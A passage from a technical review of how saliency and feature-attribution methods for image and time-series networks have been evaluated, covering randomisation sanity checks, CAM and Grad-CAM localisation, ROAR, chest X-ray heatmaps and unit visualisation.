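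Lundberg and Lee reused the same network and the conversion from 8 to 3, and tested on 20 random images. Methods that approximated Shapley values more closely changed the log-odds more. Lundberg and Lee may have used so few images because each SHAP map took 50,000 samples.

The erasing test also favours some methods by construction. In a linear model, erasing pixel $i$ changes the log-odds between two classes by exactly the difference in their $w_ix_i$, so gradient times input ranks the pixels perfectly. More generally, the test measures the effect of turning ink black, which is what a method with a black reference estimates. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation have no reference and can give high scores to pixels that are already black, where erasing does nothing. The gap on the left side of a 3 helps identify it, but the test can't check whether a map is right about that gap because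 it only erases ink and never adds it.

### Five pixels and two random networks

A simple example consists of a five-pixel image, with a three-pixel stroke on a black background, and two untrained linear models with random weights.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First model's weights | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Second model's weights | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
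| First map (weights times image) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second map (weights times image) | 0 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

In both models, the largest absolute weight belongs to pixel 5, which is background. Yet both maps are blank there and have scores only on the stroke. If the plotting software ignores signs, as it often does, both heatmaps show the stroke. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same two maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) likewise multiplied a real image by each of two random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the product.

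Numerical comparison can mislead in the same way. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 when the orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. If we ignore signs, the correlation between the two maps above is 0.68 over all five pixels but −0.5 over the three stroke pixels, so all of the apparent agreement comes from the two blank pixels. If we keep the signs, the correlation over all five pixels is −0.37.

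Larger images make this worse if they are mostly black. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the rest get unrelated positive scores. The rank correlation is then roughly

$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

which is 0.86 for a half-black image and 0.98 for one that is 80% black, like a typical MNIST digit.

Whether the background stays blank depends on how the programmer stores the pixels. Many programs standardise them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In the five-pixel image, this turns 0 into −1.22 and 1 into 0.82. The first map becomes (−0.98, −0.41, 0.24, 0.73, 1.47). Its two largest scores are now on the background, so the stroke no longer stands out. The change is milder on MNIST, where the average pixel is about 0.13 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so black becomes −0.42 and full ink becomes 2.82. The background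 still gets scores, but the multiplier on the ink is nearly seven times as large, so the digit will usually remain visible.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) isolated this effect by comparing two networks. The first takes MNIST pixels from 0 to 1, and the second takes the same pixels shifted to run from −1 to 0. The networks have the same weights, and different first-layer biases cancel the shift, so both give the same output for every digit. Their gradient and guided backpropagation maps were also identical, but their maps differed for gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. In the shifted version, ink is 0 and background is −1, so multiplying by the input blanks out the digit instead of its surroundings.

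Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed this test, because shifting the image and the baseline together leaves $x_i - x'_i$ unchanged. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the pattern appeared in the attribution map. A black baseline also gives black pixels a score of zero, however much the network relies on them, because they equal the baseline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a photograph of a black camera.

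### Randomising weights and labels

If an attribution map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning disappears. Adebayo and colleagues tested maps for this in two ways. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

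They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. The small networks were trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in the same format. They compared maps using rank correlation with and without signs. For ImageNet they also measured visual similarity using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a comparison of edge directions.

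| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Changed | Changed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, outline of the object remained | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

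When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers in an ImageNet model, the outline of a junco, a small bird, stayed visible in the integrated gradients map. Multiplying by the input therefore carries the picture into the map on photographs too, so MNIST didn't create the problem. They found it especially prominent, though, on sparse images such as MNIST digits. They compared the maps that barely changed to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model.

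The label test has a narrower basis because it used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Running it on ImageNet would have meant training a very large network from scratch to memorise shuffled labels. The evidence about labels therefore comes from images with black backgrounds, where the object's outline is most likely to survive in the heatmap.

MNIST's background had already caused a dispute. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that trained and random networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied within months in a note about the paper. They pointed out that nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, that black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, and that the workshop analysis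 had dropped the signs of the scores. These choices pushed the rank correlation between the trained and random networks' explanations close to 1.

When Sundararajan and Taly repeated the analysis on 50 digits and kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it was about 0.4. They showed that this remaining correlation also came from the input, since multiplying the same non-black pixels by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.42. They claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then reported results with and without signs. This resolved the question about the correlations, but a practical problem remained because people look at heatmaps and seldom compute correlations.

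### Objections and corrections

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested integrated gradients with and without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. On photographs, removing the factor roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation, and the maps began to look random once a few layers were randomised. For the transformer BERT, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, the attributions from both versions changed as soon as randomisation began.

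They give two reasons. First, BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible outline to carry over. Second, a word's score is the sum over that list, and the positive and negative terms largely cancel. The contrast between images and text may be less sharp than it looks, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Rank correlation with signs also fell to about zero on the photographs. Their advice to compare maps with and without the multiplier is sound either way and takes almost no extra work.

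Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a correction in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They noticed that for an MNIST image of a 3, the gradient-times-input maps for "7" and "5" also showed a 3. Their method computes a map for every label and keeps a pixel only if the predicted label gives it the highest positive score or the lowest negative score of any label. The map went almost blank when they randomised any layer of an ImageNet network, and the digit disappeared from the map when they shuffled MNIST's labels.

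This success is partly automatic. In a random network every label has the same chance of giving a pixel its highest score, so with ImageNet's 1,000 labels almost no pixels remain. That solves the visual problem but is little evidence that the pixels remaining in a trained network's heatmap are the right ones. Gupta and Arora themselves asked for subtler tests that disturb the network less.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may well respond to the digit too, in which case the two maps agree even if the attribution method is perfectly sensitive to the network. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, could have the same problem.

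They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both the trained network and the images used for the test. The remedy is to compare trained and random networks over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the same image $x$:

$$\sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big[\text{map}(x; M_t) - \text{map}(x; M_{\text{random}})\big]$$

For one such task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. For another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the added shape. Each network's map highlighted the object that mattered for its task.

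Yona and Greenfeld also pasted together pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, so that only one picture determined the label. A trained network's map covered the espresso, while a random network's map covered both pictures. Guided backpropagation, the clearest failure in the original tests, passed all of these tests. The study covers only two attribution methods and relies on example maps, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that failing on standard MNIST doesn't prove a method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld add that their revised test may be too weak to be very useful, since both methods passed it.

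The results of the weight test depend on the network as well as the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that they depended more on the detector than on the attribution method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. A method that outputs fresh random noise each time would get the best possible score, because two unrelated noise maps have an SSIM near zero. Plain gradients in deep networks are quite noisy, which may partly explain why they score so well.

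Randomising from the top also leaves much unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a bound on how often weak activations would outweigh strong ones under random weights. The bound is about 3% for two equally large groups, one at least ten times as active as the other.

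Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found regions that affected the network's output more than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. For guided backpropagation, this is nearly the opposite of the weight test's result. Blurring produces unnatural images, but it tests the trained network, which is the one people want explained. They conclude that the weight test can show whether a map responds to the network at all, but that researchers should not use it to choose between methods that pass.

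### What researchers use instead of digits

Researchers in this area still use digits. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) describes MNIST as widely used for evaluating explanation methods, and presents its own maps as better partly because they show finer details of a 3. The random-weight examples undermine this kind of visual judgement. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) uses 25,000 digits to compare SHAP values across a decision tree, a set of boosted trees and a convolutional network.

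Most recent work on vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, checks attribution on photographs. *DAVE* (2026) uses ImageNet to test whether high scores fall on the labelled object and how quickly the network's output drops as pixels are removed. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) divides each photograph into 196 patches and sets them to zero one at a time, once from highest score to lowest and once in reverse. If the map is faithful, the output should drop early in the first case and stay high for longer in the second. The gap between the two curves on ImageNet was 0.38 for the paper's own method and 0.27 for the older attention rollout. This is the MNIST erasing test on a larger scale, but a zeroed patch in a photograph doesn't look like ordinary background.

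The weight test is also still used, mostly as the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues recommended. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied it to 100 ImageNet images because its maps resemble the output of an edge detector. The correlation between maps from the trained and random networks was 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4%. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers both from the top down and from the bottom up.

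Some researchers build images for which they know the right answer, much as Yona and Greenfeld did with their espresso and baboon. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution on transformers and convolutional networks, cites two synthetic datasets of this kind, FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI.

No single score has replaced judging heatmaps by eye. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness and notes that methods with completeness built in trivially satisfy one of them. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 attribution methods on ten network architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Faithfulness correlation, a common measure, was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of network and method for which it had a value.

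## ImageNet and heatmaps judged by where the object is

ImageNet's bounding boxes gave researchers a marked location to compare a heatmap with, which MNIST lacks because the digit is the whole picture. The ImageNet competition included a localisation task, in which a program had to name the object and draw a box around it, so anyone who could turn a heatmap into a box could get a score for it. Researchers began doing this in 2013 and came to treat a good location score as a sign of a good explanation.

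### From a gradient to a box

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of a category's score with respect to every pixel. At each pixel they kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels and called the result a saliency map. They had trained their network only on category labels, not object locations.

A saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. To get a box around the whole dog, Simonyan and colleagues also used the photograph's colours. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background's. A segmentation program then used these samples to separate the object from the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected object region.

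They entered this method in the 2013 competition. An image counted as an error unless one of the program's five guesses had both the right label and a well-placed box. A box was well placed if its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, was at least one half. The method's error rate was 46.4%. The winner, which had trained on boxes, got 29.9%, but their own 2012 entry, which had also trained on boxes, got 50.0%. The score measures the whole pipeline, so part of the credit belongs to the segmentation program.

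### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer of a network holds a small grid of activations for each channel, and positions in the grid still correspond to positions in the photograph. Many networks then passed these grids through fully connected layers, which mix all the positions together. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced those layers with global average pooling, which simply averages each channel over its grid. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at one of $Z$ positions, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects channel $k$ to category $c$. Apart from a constant, the category's score is

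$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Swapping the order of the two sums gives $M_c$, the class activation map (CAM). The average of $M_c$ over the grid is the score, so the map shows how much each position contributed to the score.

Suppose the grid has four positions and two channels, one that responds to dogs' muzzles and one that responds to grass:

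| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle channel | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass channel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Map for "whippet" (weights 1 and 0.5) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Map for "lawn mower" (weights −0.5 and 2) | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

Both categories score 1.5, but the evidence comes from different parts of the picture. To draw a box, Zhou and colleagues kept every position above 20% of the map's maximum and enclosed the largest connected region. For "whippet" the cut-off is 0.8, so the box covers the whole picture, including the grass. Raising the cut-off to 30%, or 1.2, shrinks the box to the top right corner, with no change to the network or the map.

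The best CAM network had a top-5 localisation error of 42.9% on the competition's test images. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 37.1% by using a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely categories and one loose box for the third. AlexNet, which was trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%. The comparison is impressive, but it depends on the nearly six points gained by changing how the boxes were drawn and allotted.

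CAM works only if average pooling comes right before the output. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain each network, which usually cost one or two points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by taking the channel weights from the gradient:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

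In a network with average pooling, the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero. The lawn-mower map in the example becomes 0, 0, 1, 1.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared the three methods on VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Method | Wrong label (top-1) | Wrong label or wrong box (top-1) | Wrong box, among correctly labelled images |
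|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, as in Simonyan and colleagues | 30.4% | 61.1% | 44% |
| CAM, on a modified VGG-16 | 33.4% | 57.2% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38% |

Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM comes from its unmodified network, which labels more images correctly. Among correctly labelled images, CAM placed its boxes slightly better, though that set of images differed somewhat between the two networks. CAM also had a lower top-5 localisation error, at 45.1% compared with 46.4% for Grad-CAM.

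Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, recommended judging the map for the true category, whatever the network predicted, to avoid this mixture. Published top-1 localisation accuracy on ImageNet had risen from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7% with later methods. But when they gave every method its best cut-off and the same number of images with bounding boxes for tuning, the five most recent methods showed no major improvement over CAM. A localiser trained directly on those tuning images, ten per category, beat every method.

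The bounding boxes influenced how researchers judged these maps more than why they developed them. CAM and Grad-CAM depend on a grid of activations that convolutional layers keep for any kind of image, so much of their design comes from the architecture. The boxes gave researchers a public score and a ranking to compete on. Their influence was limited, though. Choe and colleagues note that researchers seldom scored gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution on localisation benchmarks.

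### Ducks, lakes and centred boxes

A network can recognise an object partly by its surroundings, and a faithful map should then highlight the surroundings. Choe and colleagues use ducks as their example. Suppose that a tenth of all image patches in a dataset come from duck photographs. Water fills 40% of the patches in those photographs and 4% elsewhere. Duck feet fill 1%, and similar-looking feet fill 0.2% elsewhere. Then

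$$p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water}) = \frac{0.1\times0.40}{0.1\times0.40+0.9\times0.04}\approx 0.53, \qquad p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet}) = \frac{0.1\times0.01}{0.1\times0.01+0.9\times0.002}\approx 0.36$$

A patch of water is stronger evidence of a duck than the duck's feet are. A heatmap that correctly scores patches by this evidence scores the water higher than the feet, so no cut-off can separate the bird from the water. Choe and colleagues prove more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of how probable the object is given each patch, a heatmap can mark out the object exactly only if every part of it is at least as strong evidence as the surrounding background.

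One remedy is to add photographs of lakes without ducks. If water filled 20% of the patches in the other photographs, $p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})$ would fall to 0.18. So whether a faithful map covers the duck depends partly on what else is in the dataset.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a map can cover the object without depending on the network. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so Choe and colleagues included a centre baseline, which gives every image the same heatmap, brightest in the middle and fading outwards. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) builds it as a bell curve whose standard deviation is a quarter of the image's width. The cut-off determines the size of the resulting box, which is always centred.

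A fixed, centred box can do well on ImageNet because of the size of the objects. If a box and an object have the same centre and shape, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. A centred box that fills 40% of the image therefore has an IoU of at least one half with any such object that fills between 20% and 80%. The average ImageNet object fills 35.8%. Real objects sit off-centre and vary in shape, so the success rate is lower, but a location score still means little unless we subtract the score a fixed box would get.

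### Removing pixels and retraining the network

The erasing test from MNIST is less reliable on photographs, because a network may fail on any picture full of grey holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
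2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each version.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

If the method found the informative pixels, the new networks should do worse than they would if pixels had been removed at random. Hooker and colleagues ran this test with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds).

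After a random 90% of the pixels were removed, the original ImageNet network classified 0.5% of the images correctly, while retrained networks classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a scattered tenth of them is enough for a retrained network to classify most images. The table gives accuracy after 90% of the pixels are removed, and lower accuracy means a better ranking of pixels.

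| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

Three popular methods did worse than chance on all three datasets, and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than chance when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared, which adds noise to the image 15 times, squares each resulting gradient and averages the squares, did far better than any other method in the table. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did no better than chance. Squaring a single map helped only a little, so the large gain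 requires both squaring and averaging.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the image. This may explain much of the result, because a new network can recognise a dog from a few leftover pixels, so a ranking has to remove the entire dog to do well. In line with this, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR is biased towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) shows the same bias, since its own map scored slightly below Grad-CAM's before smoothing and similar to it afterwards. Although ROAR needs no bounding boxes, it too favours a compact blob that covers the object.

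The retrained network is also not the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original network recognised whippets by their collars and the heatmap correctly showed this. Once the collars are removed from the images, a new network can learn from muzzles instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct heatmap would fail ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information is a problem, and test several levels of removal partly for that reason. Their results are strong evidence that the top-ranked pixels held little information that the others lacked, but weaker evidence about what the original network used.

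The original study left out Grad-CAM, which did well when others ran the test on CIFAR-10. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10's small images because retraining on ImageNet, for eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, was infeasible. Hooker and colleagues, at Google, had trained five networks on each of 180 altered versions of ImageNet. Available computing power determined the choice of dataset, as it had for tests with shuffled labels on MNIST.

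### Chest X-rays

Radiologists can outline a finding on a chest X-ray much as ImageNet's workers drew boxes around objects, so the location test is easy to apply to X-rays. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others marked the same images to provide a human score. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients, according to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which uses it to evaluate language models that accept images. One measure was the hit rate, the share of findings for which a map's highest point, or the point a radiologist picked, fell inside the outline.

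Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all of them did worse than the radiologists. It fell furthest short on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which are the least like ImageNet objects. Harvard Medical School titled its account of the study *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, extended the comparison to several hospitals. They took a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet, and trained them on X-rays from one US hospital. They tested both models at that hospital, on the Stanford images that Saporta and colleagues had used, and on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% on the convolutional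 network and 38.1% on the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. In Hanoi, Grad-CAM's hit rate on the convolutional network was only 32.7% over all marked findings.

One finding, an enlarged heart, had a high hit rate of 96.4% at the training hospital. But the heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map could hit it by marking the same spot in every image.

In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a fixed position contributes to localization scores. Qiu kept the size of each box that a method produced but shifted it, placed it at random or centred it in the image, then used the best of these three controls for each finding. A box counted as correct if at least a tenth of it lay inside the radiologist's box. On 984 boxes from the same US hospital's collection, the control found every enlarged heart.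 Averaged over eight findings, CAM scored 49.0% and its control 39.2%. On the seven findings other than the heart, CAM reliably beat its control on two and Grad-CAM on three. On the Stanford images, Grad-CAM scored 59.8% and its control 60.6%.

Moving a heatmap's boxes to the centre sometimes made them more accurate. Qiu made one heatmap with DINOv2, a network trained on everyday photographs, by looking for patches that differed from the same spot in other X-rays. With a minimum IoU of 0.1, its boxes were right for 14.1% of findings, while the same boxes moved to the centre were right for 36.2%. Radiologists, however, did better than their controls on between four and seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and whose outlines served as the answer.

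Qiu's study also separates location from faithfulness more directly than the ImageNet work does. The PACE method multiplies the class activation map by a map of unusual patches from a second network, which plays no part in the classifier's decision. Qiu tested faithfulness by covering each cell of a 16-by-16 grid in turn, recording how the classifier's score changed, and correlating the changes with each heatmap.

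| Method | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the effect of covering each cell |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 52.7% | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.20 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.15 |

The method with the best location score gave the least faithful map, and the faithfulness order was the same on all three networks Qiu tested. The location order is less certain, because PACE scored below both rivals when Qiu used either of two other rules for drawing boxes. Covering part of an X-ray, like deleting pixels, also creates an unnatural image. Still, multiplying a map by information the classifier never had should make it less faithful, and Qiu's measurements are consistent with this.

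Hospitals would mostly want heatmaps to warn them that a prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can do this by measuring how strongly each one concentrated on the chest, compared with an evenly spread map. They then calculated how often a correct positive finding would have a higher concentration than a false one, where chance is 50%. For the convolutional network, the figure was 48% at the training hospital and 62% in Hanoi. Using the network's confidence instead, measured as the distance from its decision threshold, gave 65% and 69%.

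Combining the two didn't help. A detector fitted at the training hospital gained essentially nothing from the heatmaps there and got worse in Hanoi, because the relation between heatmap concentration and error reversed. Among equally confident predictions, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. Much of the reversal probably reflects a different mix of findings, but a hospital that installed such a detector would not know its mix of errors in advance. The maps passed the weight-randomisation test, so they did depend on what the network had learned. However, a confident false alarm tends to be based on something in the chest, as a correct finding is.

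A review of Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a lung-disease classifier, was more favourable. Clinicians judged that 95 of 100 maps matched the expected region at least partly, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. But all 100 came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether maps for incorrect predictions would look different.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) contains a more persuasive example, although it is only one image. The classifier had wrongly reported a collapsed lung, and all four heatmap methods highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. The network had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, a mistake similar to the one in the duck and lake example. The heatmaps were useful because they highlighted something other than the disease.

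### Time series

A heatmap is much harder to judge by eye when the input is a table of fifty measurements over fifty moments. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built data in which they knew which values were informative. They filled each table with random series, then added 1 to a chosen block of values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They combined ten arrangements of the informative values with seven kinds of random series to make 70 datasets. They trained recurrent networks, transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which slide their filters along the time axis, and reported results for models with accuracy above 95%.

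Because Ismail and colleagues had generated the data themselves, they could replace highly ranked values with new random ones generated by the same process. The altered tables still looked like normal data, so they did not need to retrain the network to avoid the problem Hooker and colleagues had identified. They also measured precision, the share of highlighted values that were informative, and recall, the share of informative values that the map highlighted. A network may not need every informative value, so knowing which values are informative, like knowing an object's bounding box, is only a guide to what the network uses.

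Most of the maps were poor, and many were about as good as a random ranking. They usually found the right moments but then highlighted nearly every measurement at those moments. Ismail and colleagues improved the maps by blanking out one moment at a time to see how much the map changed, doing the same for single measurements, and multiplying the two results. On a temporal convolutional network, this raised the gradient's combined precision and recall score from 0.33 to 0.40 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.23 to 0.34 when it moved. The correction needs far more computation than a plain gradient.

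Ismail and colleagues then gave the same tables to an ordinary convolutional network as images, and the maps picked out the informative block. They also got good maps when they flattened each table into one long series. But when they treated one axis of MNIST images as time, the maps were poor. Across the experiments, architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of heatmap method did. Heatmaps therefore succeed on photographs partly because the networks process their input as a picture, not only because of ImageNet. Ismail and colleagues still advise against turning every time series into an image, since this often makes the model less accurate.

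## ImageNet and the search for what single units detect

A heatmap explains one prediction about one picture. Some researchers instead wanted to know what each unit inside a network responds to across all pictures, and they mostly studied networks trained on ImageNet. The dataset affected their findings because its photographs and labels had shaped the units, and because researchers often used the same photographs to describe what the units detected.

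### The photographs that excite a unit most

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that give the highest activations. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with ImageNet's validation images. For each channel they showed the nine image patches with the strongest activations. Beside each patch they showed a reconstruction of the pattern that had caused the activation, which they computed by working backwards through the network:

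1. Set every activation in the layer to zero except the one under study.
2. Undo the pooling. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded where each maximum had been and put the value back there.
3. Set negative values to zero.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which gives a pattern in the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pattern consists of pixels.

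Units in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and units in the third to textures such as mesh. Some units in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed their common feature, the grass behind the objects.

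Zeiler and Fergus checked some reconstructions by sliding a grey square over the photograph. The channel's activation dropped when the square covered the region highlighted in its reconstruction. This support is useful because step 3 resembles guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. The test also showed that a strongly active channel may matter little to the network's answer. In one photograph, the most active channel responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct label depended on a dog.

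They also used the pictures to modify AlexNet. Its first two layers looked faulty, with few filters for medium-sized detail, so they shrank the first layer's filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. Accuracy on ImageNet improved. Few interpretability findings are tested this directly, and this test was possible because ImageNet provided a way to score accuracy.

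### Images made to excite a unit

A researcher can also make an image that excites a unit. Let $a_k(x)$ be the activation of unit $k$ for image $x$. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises

$$a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ is a penalty for looking unlike a photograph and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, report that the process doesn't work well without some constraint of this kind. They required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The finished image therefore reflects the researcher's assumptions about photographs as well as the unit.

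When they made images for "dumbbell", every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network might never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The method exposed a quirk of the training photographs that would probably not have shown up in an accuracy score.

DeepDream, the best-known version of the technique, starts from an ordinary photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like one, so the layer responds more strongly on the next pass. The images that became famous in 2015 were full of dogs. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) traces this to the many dog breeds in the ImageNet competition. Networks trained on places or cars produced quite different structures.

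The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, though, because the competition also has many categories of household objects, which DeepDream seldom produced. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* suggests this is because umbrellas and saxophones have little in common visually, while all birds have eyes and beaks. If so, a feature is more likely to dominate the images when many categories share it.

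### The dog-head circuit

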